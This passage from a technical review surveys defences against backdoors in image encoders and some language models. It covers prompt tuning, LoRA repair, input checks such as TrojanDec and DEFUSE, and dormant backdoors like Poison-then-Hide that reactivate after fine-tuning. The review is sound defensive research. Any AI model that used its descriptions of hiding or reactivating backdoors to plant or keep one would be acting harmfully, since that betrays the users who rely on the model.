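| 10 | FT-SAM | 3.6 | 4.8 | 33.7 |
| 100 | IMS | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| 100 | FT-SAM | 0.0 | 3.3 | 15.5 |

IMS is competitive when clean images are very scarce. With 100 images per class, updating every weight is better on all three measures. On a vision transformer, IMS stopped two attacks, but a third, whose trigger changes with the input, still succeeded 67% to 73% of the time.

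These were all classifiers trained with labels. DRUPE spreads its backdoor over many channels of the encoder, which is why pruning by sensitivity failed on it. This spread might cause problems for IMS as well.

### Prompts for CLIP

With CLIP, a defender can leave every weight unchanged and train only a few extra input vectors, known as prompts. The obvious place to add them is the class descriptions, which CLIP uses instead of a classification head.

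Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, replace the words "a photo of a" with four trainable vectors for each class and keep both encoders frozen. Their method, Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), alternates between two steps. It first searches for a small change $\delta$ to a clean image $x$ that takes the image towards another class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{pos}})\big).$$

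The suspected target is the wrong class to which CLIP already assigns the highest probability, and $x_{\text{pos}}$ is an image from that class. CBPT then trains the prompts so that CLIP classifies both $x$ and $x+\delta$ correctly and assigns the suspected target a low probability on $x+\delta$.

The choice of $x_{\text{pos}}$ affects how often attacks succeed. BadCLIP, a strong attack that tunes its trigger to match the target class, succeeded 0.5% of the time when $x_{\text{pos}}$ was the image furthest from $x$, 7.6% when it was a random image from the class, and 24.7% when it was the nearest one.

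Kong and colleagues used 16 labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a CLIP image encoder based on ResNet-50. The average success rate of seven attacks fell from 85.2% to 0.4%, and accuracy stayed at 58.9%. CleanCLIP, which updates all of CLIP's weights on clean captioned images, left the BadCLIP attack with a success rate of 94.4%.

The argument that no head can repair a poisoned encoder applies only when the representations of triggered images almost exactly match those of the target class. New text vectors, which amount to a new head, can therefore work when the two are further apart. Kong and colleagues plotted BadCLIP's representations and found the triggered images inside the target class's region but visibly apart from its real members. A classifier can learn to tell them apart if it is trained on imitation triggered images with correct labels. An attack like BadEncoder,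 which places triggered images much closer to the target class, would be a harder test.

Prompts can also go inside the image encoder. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, add 50 trainable vectors to the input of each later layer of a vision transformer. This method, RVPT, trains 0.27% as many weights as CLIP contains. It doesn't search for a trigger. It minimises

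$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{L-D}\sum_{l=D+1}^{L}\cos\big(c^l(x), \sigma^l(x)\big),$$

summed over the images in a batch. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $c^l$ and $\sigma^l$ are the image's features at layer $l$ with and without the prompts. $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the layer where the prompts start, and $\alpha$ is 2. The second term pushes the features away from the original ones, so only what the classification task needs should survive. The response to the trigger should disappear along with everything else.

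Zhang, He and colleagues compared RVPT with a new linear head trained on the same kind of clean ImageNet images. The figures are attack success rates, except in the last column.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP | Clean accuracy (BadCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 98.5% | 87.2% | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| CleanCLIP, all weights | 23.8% | 0.3% | 11.1% | 89.7% | 57.6% |
| New linear head | 3.1% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 59.3% |
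| RVPT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 61.8% |

A new head alone stopped three of these attacks but did nothing against BadCLIP. Even where the new head stopped the attack, the model often misclassified triggered images. With BadNets, it classified only 28% of them correctly, compared with 59% for RVPT and 58% for a clean CLIP.

Prompts in later layers helped more than prompts in early ones, and most of the benefit came from about the last six layers. Zhang, He and colleagues suggest that early layers mix useful and useless features too thoroughly for prompts to separate them.

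RVPT's weakness is that it throws away features other tasks may need. After tuning on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, fell from 31% to 17%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and similar images, it fell from 67% to 58%. When the repaired encoder was used in LLaVA, a language model that describes pictures, the backdoor stopped working, but the captions' score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human captions, dropped from 6.2 to 4.5. Losing these features probably matters for an encoder that many systems share, though it hardly matters for one fixed classification task.

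Both methods train very few weights, but both require running more than a head. CBPT has to backpropagate through the image encoder to find $\delta$, and RVPT has to backpropagate to the earliest layer with a prompt. The ImageNet tests of both methods used a single target class, bananas.

### Low-rank updates and adapters

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen network. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

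$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\ A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d},\ r \ll d .$$

With $d = 768$ and $r = 8$, the defender trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses LoRA to repair language models. It chooses particular layers, but only for detection. On clean calibration texts, it scores each layer by how well the layer separates groups of texts, and keeps the best three. It measures how far a new text lies from the clean average at those layers, and adds a second score for unusual jumps from one layer to the next. On BART, a text model with an encoder and a decoder, the detector's AUC against BadNets was 99 with the chosen layers and 75 with all of them (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing).

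The repair works on the texts that the detector flags. The suspect model serves as a frozen teacher, and a copy with LoRA adapters is the student. Training changes only the adapters and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{student}(x')\,\Vert\,\text{teacher}(x')\big) + \lambda_2\, \text{CE}\big(\text{student}(x), y\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Training pushes the student's predictions away from the teacher's on flagged texts $x'$ and keeps them correct on clean labelled texts $x$. CE is cross-entropy, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two aims.

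On SST-2, a set of film reviews, attack success after the repair was 5.8% or lower in all 16 combinations of four attacks and four models. Two of the models have about 3 billion weights, so these results are better evidence about large models than most image experiments. The repair doesn't need a very good detector. In an attack on BERT that uses sentence structure as its trigger, the detector missed 44% of the triggered texts, but the repair still cut attack success to 5.5%.

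This repair has two limitations. The defender needs triggered inputs to learn from, so the repair can't begin until an attack has arrived. Also, SST-2 has only two classes, positive and negative, so a student that disagrees with the teacher's wrong answer must be right. With 1,000 classes, the student could disagree with the teacher and still be wrong.

A literature search found no test of LoRA or any similar adapter for removing a backdoor from an image encoder. Adapters probably have enough capacity to do this, since *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes attacks that plant a backdoor in a language model through an adapter changing less than 0.88% of the weights. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) deals with backdoors that arrive in downloaded adapters. A user can remove such a backdoor by deleting the adapter, but also loses whatever else the adapter does. In a poisoned encoder, however, the backdoor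 is in the original weights $W$, so deleting an adapter that repairs the encoder brings the backdoor back.

### Clustering unlearning with some layers frozen

Most of these repairs need labels. SSL-Cleanse doesn't, but its removal step updates the whole encoder. Freezing some layers would reduce the compute this step needs, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, suggests using detection at each layer to decide where to prune or fine-tune. The same literature search found no test of clustering-based unlearning with part of the encoder frozen, so what follows is reasoning, not an experimental result.

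Most of the procedure would still work if only part of the encoder were retrained. Clustering the images only requires running the encoder. The trigger search sends gradients through the encoder to the pixels without changing any weights. The reference representations come from the original encoder, which Zheng and colleagues already freeze. If the early layers are frozen, the reference encoder and the repaired one can share them, which saves memory.

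The step that can break is the last one, where training pulls the representation of a triggered image back to where it belongs. Split the encoder into frozen early layers $f_1$ and trainable later layers $f_2$, so that $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$. Take a cat $x$, its triggered version $\mathcal{T}(x)$ and an aeroplane $x_t$ from the target class. The repaired layers $f_2'$ have to satisfy

$$f_2'\big(f_1(\mathcal{T}(x))\big) \approx f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2'\big(f_1(x_t)\big) \approx f(x_t).$$

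If the frozen layers already give the triggered cat and the aeroplane the same output, no choice of $f_2'$ can do both. If the outputs are merely close, $f_2'$ has to stretch the difference by a factor of about

$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_t)\rVert}{\lVert f_1(\mathcal{T}(x))-f_1(x_t)\rVert}.$$

The frozen layers also have to preserve what the triggered image shows. If they produce the same features for a triggered cat and a triggered truck, the later layers might learn to move both away from the aeroplanes, but they can't separate the cat from the truck. Attack success would fall, but triggered images would still be misclassified.

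The similarities Feng and colleagues report for BadEncoder, 0.99 with the trigger and 0.24 without it, suggest how hard this could be. They correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 1.23 between vectors of length 1, so a layer added after the encoder would have to stretch the differences between triggered images almost ninefold, and in the right directions. Training only the last layer or two could run into the same problem if the triggered images have already converged before those layers.

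A defender can check this before choosing what to freeze. SSL-Cleanse has recovered a trigger, so the defender can add it to images from several clusters and compare their outputs at each layer with one another and with those of the target cluster. Retraining should begin at a layer before the one where the differences mostly disappear. For a small patch, that layer may be late in the network, because the parts of an image far from the patch keep their own features until the network combines them. A trigger like CTRL's covers the whole image and could require retraining from a much earlier layer.

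A defender who trains only the normalisation weights doesn't have to choose a layer, because these weights are spread throughout the encoder. T-Core uses them to damage an encoder, but a defender could instead train them with SSL-Cleanse's unlabelled loss. It is not known whether training the 9,600 normalisation weights in a ResNet-18 is enough to undo a backdoor, but testing this would take little compute.

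## Checking inputs when no weight can be changed

Some users can't change any of the encoder's weights. A company may offer the encoder only as an online service that takes an image and returns a representation, or a finished product may depend on one fixed copy. These users can't remove a backdoor, but they can check each image as it arrives and, if it looks suspicious, refuse it, restore it, or correct its representation.

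Unlike removal, which changes the model so that the trigger stops working, input checking leaves the backdoor in the encoder. The trigger still works on any image that passes the check, and the user has to keep checking for as long as the encoder is in use. The four methods below use only the encoder's outputs.

### TrojanDec

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) checks an input without needing any clean images. It slides a square mask across the image and compares the representation of each masked copy with that of the original. While most of the trigger is visible, the trigger controls the representation, so the similarity is high. In one example, similarities were mostly above 0.9 until the mask hid a quarter of the trigger, and then mostly below 0.7. The similarities therefore form two groups if the image has a trigger and one group if it is clean. The method fills the mask with random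 pixels so that an attacker can't design a trigger that looks like the mask.

K-means can split any list of numbers in two, so TrojanDec uses the gap statistic to decide whether the split is real. Let $W_K$ be the spread within clusters (the sum of squared distances from their centres) when there are $K$ clusters, and $W_K^*$ the same quantity for evenly spread random numbers. TrojanDec flags the image if

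$$\log\frac{W_1}{W_2} \;>\; \operatorname{mean}\!\left(\log\frac{W_1^*}{W_2^*}\right) + s,$$

where $s$ is a small allowance for chance. Splitting evenly spread numbers in half reduces their spread about fourfold, so a real split has to do better than that. If a clean image's similarities follow a bell curve, the reduction is only about 2.8-fold and the image passes. Suppose instead that 60% of the similarities lie around 0.95 and 40% around 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05. The split then reduces the spread about 25-fold, and TrojanDec flags the image.

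TrojanDec repairs a flagged image by starting from the masked copy whose representation differs most from the original's, since that mask probably covers the trigger. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then fills in the masked area.

Against BadEncoder on small encoders, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1% of triggered images and flagged at most about 1% of clean ones. On CLIP and an ImageNet encoder released by Google, it missed at most 1.2% and flagged at most 3.2%. Repair cut attack success on these two encoders from at least 97% to at most 9.2%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.6 points.

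Liu and colleagues designed TrojanDec for patch triggers and leave other kinds to future work. Repair can also fail after detection succeeds. When they placed the trigger at random positions on satellite images, TrojanDec missed only 3% of the triggered images, but the attack still succeeded 21% of the time after repair.

### BackdoorIDS

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also hides parts of the image, but it can detect triggers that cover the whole image. It divides the image into a 16×16 grid and blanks out one square at a time, in random order, until three quarters are gone. Encoding the image after each step gives a sequence of about 190 representations. These change gradually for a clean image, while for an image with a trigger they barely change at first, because the trigger still controls them, and then change abruptly when too little of it is left.

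DBSCAN groups the sequence, and BackdoorIDS flags the image if it finds more than one cluster. The clustering radius depends on how much the first $k = 5$ representations $e_i$ differ from one another:

$$r = \frac{s}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} d(e_i, e_j),$$

where $d$ is cosine distance and $s$ is 5 for ResNets trained from scratch and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. Suppose the average distance at the start is 0.0005 for a triggered image and 0.004 for a clean one. With $s = 50$, the radii are 0.025 and 0.2. A jump of 0.4 then splits the triggered sequence, while the clean one stays together as long as its steps are small.

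Huang and colleagues added triggers to 5% of the test images. The figures are percentages, except for the caption score in the last row. Every flagged image counts as an error in clean accuracy.

| Attack and encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 17.4 | 79.1 → 65.7 | 4.5 |
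| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8 | 19.2 | 75.0 → 56.0 | 7.6 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 57.5 → 42.5 | 6.9 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8 | 25.8 | 61.4 → 46.9 | 4.1 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 85.3 → 68.7 (caption score) | 3.0 |

False alarms are a serious problem. In the BadEncoder test, BackdoorIDS flagged about 1,250 triggered images and 4,300 clean ones, and triggers would normally be much rarer than 5%. On CLIP with a vision transformer, a coarser 8×8 grid cut false alarms from 25.8% to 6.7%, but detection fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. Many users would probably prefer that setting. Detection on this encoder failed completely when JPEG compression reduced image quality below 40 on a scale of 100.

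TrojanDec did much better than BackdoorIDS in nearly the same BadEncoder test, with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a 10×10 patch and house numbers as the later task. It missed no triggered images and flagged 0.1% of clean ones. However, different groups ran the two tests, and Huang and colleagues didn't include TrojanDec in their comparison. TrojanDec looks like the better choice for patches, but BackdoorIDS has better evidence for whole-image triggers because it was tested on BadVision, which uses one.

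### DEFUSE

Chen and colleagues designed both DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense. DEFUSE reconstructs the input image from the suspect encoder's representation of it. If an image of a truck contains the trigger and the encoder represents it as a banana, the reconstruction will probably show a banana, and the mismatch with the input reveals the trigger.

To do the redrawing, the defender fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to take the suspect encoder's representations in place of text prompts. Most of the generator stays frozen. The redrawn picture never matches the original pixel by pixel, because a representation leaves out details such as exact positions. DEFUSE therefore compares the two pictures using DINOv2. With $f$ for the suspect encoder, $G$ for the generator and $\phi$ for DINOv2, the score is

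$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(f(x)))\big),$$

and DEFUSE flags the image if the score is below a threshold. On three attacks, this score had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Comparing pixels directly gave only 0.61 to 0.74.

Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE against seven attacks on ResNet-18 and CLIP encoders. It caught 75.5% to 98.0% of triggered images, with the lowest rate on CTRL and the highest on an attack on captioned data. Of the images it flagged, 77% to 92% were triggered. Half of the test set seems to have been triggered, which would mean DEFUSE flagged 8% to 23% of clean images. Its generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, but it also worked on other kinds of images. DEFUSE caught 87% of triggered chest X-rays and flagged 17% of clean ones. On one set of aerial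 photographs, it caught 80% of triggered images and flagged 2% of clean ones.

Rare triggers are harder to find. In a test on training data with 1% of the images poisoned, DEFUSE could remove at most 10% of the data. It found 93% of the poison from the attack on captioned data but only 39% of the poison from BadEncoder. Training an extra classifier using 10,000 clean images raised both figures above 99%.

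An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can make a faint change to the triggered image so that the redrawn picture matches it better. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78, but adding random noise before the check brought it back to 0.90. An attacker who expected the noise might lower it again.

DEFUSE can also repair an image by adding some noise and using the generator, guided by the representation, to remove it. This cut attack success from 95% to 8% in one test and from 89% to zero in another. However, the classifier got only 22% and 28% of the triggered images right, respectively, so refusing the image would be safer for most purposes.

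### The Platonic Defense

The Platonic Defense compares the suspect encoder's representation of an image with those from trusted encoders. By default, these are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images. The defense is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways.

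Vectors from different encoders aren't directly comparable, so Chen and colleagues train a network to judge how well they fit together. Its output is an energy $E$, which is low for a good fit:

$$-E = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h^{s}, h^{r_k}\big) + \beta .$$

Here $h^s$ and $h^{r_k}$ are the network's processed versions of the suspect representation and the $k$-th of $K$ reference representations, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training needs clean images but no triggered ones. The network sees matched sets, in which all the representations come from one image, and $M$ mismatched sets for each of them. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, it minimises

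$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(-E_{\text{matched}}) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big).$$

A triggered truck then looks like a mismatched set, because the suspect encoder represents a banana and the references represent a truck.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched sets is at least the mutual information between the suspect and reference representations. They also show that a detector with gap $\gamma$ makes each kind of error with probability at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ measures how much the energies vary. This bound is weak if the energies are known only to lie between $a$ and $b$. In that case $\kappa^2 = (b-a)^2/4$, and because the gap can't exceed $b-a$, the bound never drops below $e^{-1/2}$, about 61%. Both results concern mismatched clean images, and a triggered image may be a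 less obvious mismatch.

The experimental results are much stronger. Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, and two on CLIP. AUROC averaged 0.94 for DINO and 0.95 for CLIP.

The method can also correct a representation. A second version of the network learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's representations, using the references as a guide. It then applies this step repeatedly to the representation of a new image. On DINO, correction cut average attack success from 99% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 77%. On CLIP, attack success fell to zero, and accuracy on triggered images was 55%.

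### If the trusted encoders share the backdoor

The Platonic Defense fails if the reference encoders respond to the trigger as the suspect encoder does. DEFUSE has the same weakness, because if DINOv2 also encoded the triggered image as a banana, its output would match the redrawn picture. Chen and colleagues show that large encoders trained separately mostly agree on which clean images are similar, but not that they would disagree about triggered ones.

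They tested the premise with four reference models (DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec), corrupting anywhere from none to all four. The attack never succeeded when none were corrupted.

| References corrupted | Attack success if SigLIP2 is clean | Attack success if SigLIP2 is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 25.7% |
| Two | 0–0.5% | 46.2–78.2% |
| Three | 3.9% | 67.9–96.0% |
| Four | – | 100% |

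The correction depends heavily on SigLIP2, so adding references helps less than you would expect from their number. SigLIP2 is one of only two references in the default set-up.

Corrupting the references reduced accuracy on clean and triggered images by almost the same amount. With both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 corrupted, accuracy was 4.3% on clean images and 4.1% on triggered ones. The corrected representation therefore seems to come mostly from the references, even when the suspect encoder has represented the image properly.

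A user who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP2 still has good reason to keep the suspect encoder if the later stages of an existing product accept only that encoder's representations. A user starting a new project would usually do better to build on a trusted encoder.

The experiment shows what happens when references are corrupted, but it doesn't measure how likely that is. One attacker would rarely control training at several large laboratories, but the laboratories may collect the same poisoned images from the web. A trigger could also fool references that have no backdoor, as *Noisy Alignment* reports for BLTO on small encoders.

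### What each check costs

All four methods add work to every image. The figures for TrojanDec assume that the mask visits every position its step size allows.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanDec | None, with a ready-made diffusion model | 324 masked copies at 32×32 pixels or 64 at 224×224, plus repair if flagged |
| BackdoorIDS | None | About 190 masked copies |
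| DEFUSE | Fine-tuning an image generator for the suspect encoder | 20 to 30 generation steps and two runs of DINOv2 |
| Platonic Defense | Training a network on clean images | One run of each reference encoder, then 20 steps if correcting |

Having to check every input is one argument for producing a clean model instead, as Zhang and colleagues do with T-Core. The other is that checking leaves the backdoor in the model, so the user is exposed if a check misses a trigger or is skipped.

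The 2026 papers mainly address computing time. On one RTX 4090, BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds for a small image, 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA. Huang and colleagues consider this acceptable because LLaVA already needs 9.9 seconds to process an image, so the check adds about a third. But the relative increase is smaller for LLaVA because it also has to generate text. BackdoorIDS runs the encoder about 190 times, whereas an image classifier normally runs it once.

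Chen and colleagues found that DEFUSE works as well with 20 generation steps as with more. The Platonic Defense can also use fewer steps, but with only two, accuracy on images containing the Noisy Alignment attack's trigger dropped to 11%.

None of the three papers answers the objection that the model stays unsafe. Liu and colleagues had earlier described checks like theirs as complementary to defences that clean the model. A user who can change some weights can therefore compare the running times of the two approaches. T-Core's whole repair took 1,102 seconds on CIFAR-10. Ignoring differences in hardware, BackdoorIDS would take that long to check about 36,000 small images.

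## Whether a removed backdoor returns after fine-tuning

A defender usually checks a repair by measuring attack success once, straight afterwards. But the next user may well fine-tune the encoder for a new task, and that training can bring a backdoor back. A low attack success rate just after a repair can mean three different things:

- **The backdoor is gone.** The encoder treats the trigger as a never-poisoned encoder would, and relearns it no faster.
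- **The backdoor is suppressed.** The trigger no longer works, but the weights still hold much of what the encoder learned about it. A few poisoned images or a slightly altered trigger can restore the attack.
- **The backdoor is dormant.** It stays inactive until later training on clean data activates it.

Attack success can't distinguish these cases because it measures only which class gets the highest score. Suppose a repaired model gives a triggered truck a score of 5.0 for "truck" and 4.9 for the target class, while a never-poisoned model gives it 5.0 and −3.0. The attack fails on both models, but a tiny change to the repaired model's weights could make it succeed. Even the scores may not reveal a dormant backdoor, because whether it returns depends on how later training changes the weights.

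### A test that could tell them apart

A researcher who has poisoned an encoder, and therefore knows the trigger, could test a repair as follows:

1. Repair the poisoned encoder, and put a never-poisoned encoder of the same kind through the same repair as a control.
2. Fine-tune copies of both on clean labelled data with different layers frozen: the whole encoder, all but the last few layers, or none. In another pair, train a small share of the weights in every layer.
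3. Measure clean accuracy and attack success again. If the repaired encoder's attack success rises well above the control's, the backdoor was dormant.
4. Fine-tune further copies on a few triggered images with false labels. If the repaired encoder learns the trigger faster than the control, the backdoor was suppressed.

The clean data should cover several tasks, since a backdoor may return after fine-tuning on one task but not another. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes a backdoored language model on clean film reviews, the kind of text used to plant the backdoor, and then on programming and mathematics problems.

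*Suppression Is Not Erasure* shows why it matters to include a never-poisoned model as a control. Repairing a small language model whose backdoor came from a LoRA adapter reduced attack success to 0%. One pass through five poisoned examples then raised it to 100%, while the never-poisoned model stayed at 0%. After a second pass, both models were at 100%, so measuring only then would not have distinguished a returning backdoor from a newly learned one.

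### Suppressed backdoors

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether image classifiers trained with labels relearn a backdoor after repair. They trained each repaired classifier for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned (fewer than 25 in the CIFAR-10 tests with 5% poison). This training raised attack success by about 82 percentage points in classifiers repaired by pruning and 85 points in those repaired by fine-tuning. Attack success stayed low in models that had never been poisoned.

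The attack success rate also stayed low in models that Min and colleagues had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average rate for these models rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. So a lasting repair is possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger exactly.

To see what made that repair different, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

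$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 .$$

With ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of its mixture with the repaired one. With the exact repair, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the weights are still close to ones where it works.

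Other evidence also points to suppression. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared what happens inside the models. They picked out the neurons that respond to the trigger and measured how similar their outputs on triggered images are in two models. With $S_D^{(l)}$ for the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models at layer $l$, and $S_C^{(l)}$ for that between a clean model and the backdoored one, their backdoor existence coefficient over $N$ layers is

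$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_D^{(l)} - S_C^{(l)}}{1 - S_C^{(l)}} .$$

The coefficient is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 in the repaired model and 0.3 in the clean model, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.71. The coefficient stayed high in repaired models whose attack success was close to zero, and a small change to the trigger could make the attack work again, including on CLIP. A user can't compute the coefficient because it requires the real trigger and a clean model.

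Tests with altered triggers also need a clean model as a control, because small changes to an image can fool a model that has no backdoor. Min and colleagues ran into this problem and had to penalise changes that fooled a clean model. Dunnett and colleagues tested their pruning masks against an altered trigger on traffic signs. In half the cases the attack regained much of its strength, with success rates of 50% or more. FT-SAM, which updates every weight, did about as well as the masks.

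### Poison-then-Hide

In all these tests, somebody has to attack the model again. Poison-then-Hide, the attack by Jin and colleagues, needs no second attack during training. The attacker plants a backdoor aimed at a later task, hides it and releases the encoder. The user activates the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data.

In the main defence tests, the user fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 encoder to sort satellite images into 45 classes. Attack success rose from 0.01% before this training to 87% after it. The low starting figure was weak evidence that the backdoor had been removed, because a backdoor tied to a task can hardly show up before the model can do that task, and at that stage the model classified only 2% of clean images correctly, about as many as by guessing.

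Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, and the table covers the three that repair a ResNet-50. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and MARTINI reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to resist it. The attack success rates include triggered images that already belong to the target class, so a model with no backdoor would score about 2%.

| Repair | When applied | Just after the repair | After clean fine-tuning |
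|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01 | 87.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | Before the user's training | 0.2 | 60.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | After it | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| MIMIC, clean reference encoder | Before | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference encoder | Before | 3.8 | 47.5 |
| MIMIC, clean reference encoder | After | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference encoder | After | 2.9 | 25.1 |
| MARTINI | After | 99.9 | 81.5 |

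The distillation defence MIMIC appears to remove the backdoor in every row until the model is fine-tuned. Its results varied a lot between runs, with a margin of 25 points either way on the 47.5%. The rows with a clean reference are also of little practical use, since a defender who has a clean encoder could use it instead.

Applying Fine-Pruning after the user's training lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 62%. More training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised attack success from 20% to 48%. MARTINI lowered accuracy by about 30 points and did not weaken the attack. However, its starting figures match those of the encoder before the attacker hid the backdoor, so MARTINI may not have been tested on a dormant backdoor.

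The detectors did no better. DECREE flagged none of the five hidden encoders and none of the five fine-tuned models, as expected for a trigger that is a faint pattern over the whole image rather than a patch. Neural Cleanse flagged one fine-tuned model but marked the wrong classes as suspicious. DeDe rejects images that it can't reconstruct well from their representations. It rejected 79% of clean images on ResNet-50 and 89% on CLIP, and the attack still succeeded on 96% and 66%, respectively, of the triggered images that it accepted.

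CLIP-Inspector, a detector that works only on CLIP models, flagged all five backdoored models. After its repair, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, as low as on a model with no backdoor, and clean accuracy was 95%. The published results don't show how often it flags clean models or whether the backdoor returns if the user fine-tunes the repaired model again.

### What the attacker has to know

Poison-then-Hide works only if the attacker can guess the target class and the kind of task the user will train for, though the guess about the task doesn't have to be exact. When the attacker prepared with one set of satellite images and the user trained on another, the attack still made CLIP classify 49% of images from other classes as the target class, and DINOv2 40%.

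The attack failed when the user's images looked too different from the attacker's. An attacker who prepared with photographs of house numbers had a 45% success rate against a user who trained on house numbers, but only 0.04% against a user who trained on handwritten digits, even though the classes were the same ten digits.

More clean data didn't help the user much. With about 200 times as much data as the attacker had, attack success on house numbers was still 55%. The content of the data mattered more. When the user's training set included clean, correctly labelled copies of all 919 images the attacker had poisoned, attack success fell to zero. With half of them, results varied widely between runs. A user would hardly ever have those images, but the result suggests that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when it directly contradicts what the attacker taught the model.

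A dormant backdoor can also become active without fine-tuning. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), this happens when the model's owner carries out a request to delete some of the training data. Pruning can then remove the backdoor, but it lowers accuracy substantially.

### A text-retrieval encoder

Clean fine-tuning can also fail to weaken a backdoor that was active all along. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, studied an encoder that finds documents for a language model. It turns the question and the documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. When the question contains the word "author", the backdoor makes the encoder return poor evidence, which leads the language model to wrong answers.

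They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on 27,500 clean question–document pairs for up to 30 passes, and by pruning 30% of the weights in the linear layers before fine-tuning. They also implanted a second, known backdoor and then unlearned it, hoping the first would disappear with it. The table gives answer quality (F1, out of 100) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents. Each row shows the best result for triggered questions.

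| Defence | Questions without the trigger, before → after | Questions with the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 54.0 → 55.5 | 25.6 → 25.5 |
| Pruning, then clean fine-tuning | 54.0 → 54.2 | 25.6 → 25.5 |
| Second backdoor, each question to a different wrong document | 57.0 → 53.6 | 28.1 → 27.5 |
| Second backdoor, all questions to one document | 57.0 → 56.0 | 28.1 → 26.0 |

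A successful repair would have raised the scores in the last column to about 55, but none of them rose. The defender implanted and unlearned the second backdoor as planned. In the version with one document, that document won every comparison after implanting and none after unlearning. The attacker's backdoor remained after unlearning.

The starting scores differ because the last two rows seem to use another version of the attack, which always returns one chosen document. Xu and colleagues also adapted the implant-and-unlearn method from image classifiers, so a version designed for retrieval might do better. Still, backdoors also persist in language models that act as agents. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), attack success stayed above 90% on one benchmark and at 100% on another after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

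### Repairs designed to last, and guarantees

Min and colleagues turned their finding about mixed weights into a repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It trains on clean images and on images carrying a recovered trigger, all with correct labels. At each step it computes the gradient at a point shifted from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\ell\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2};\,x\right),\,y\right).$$

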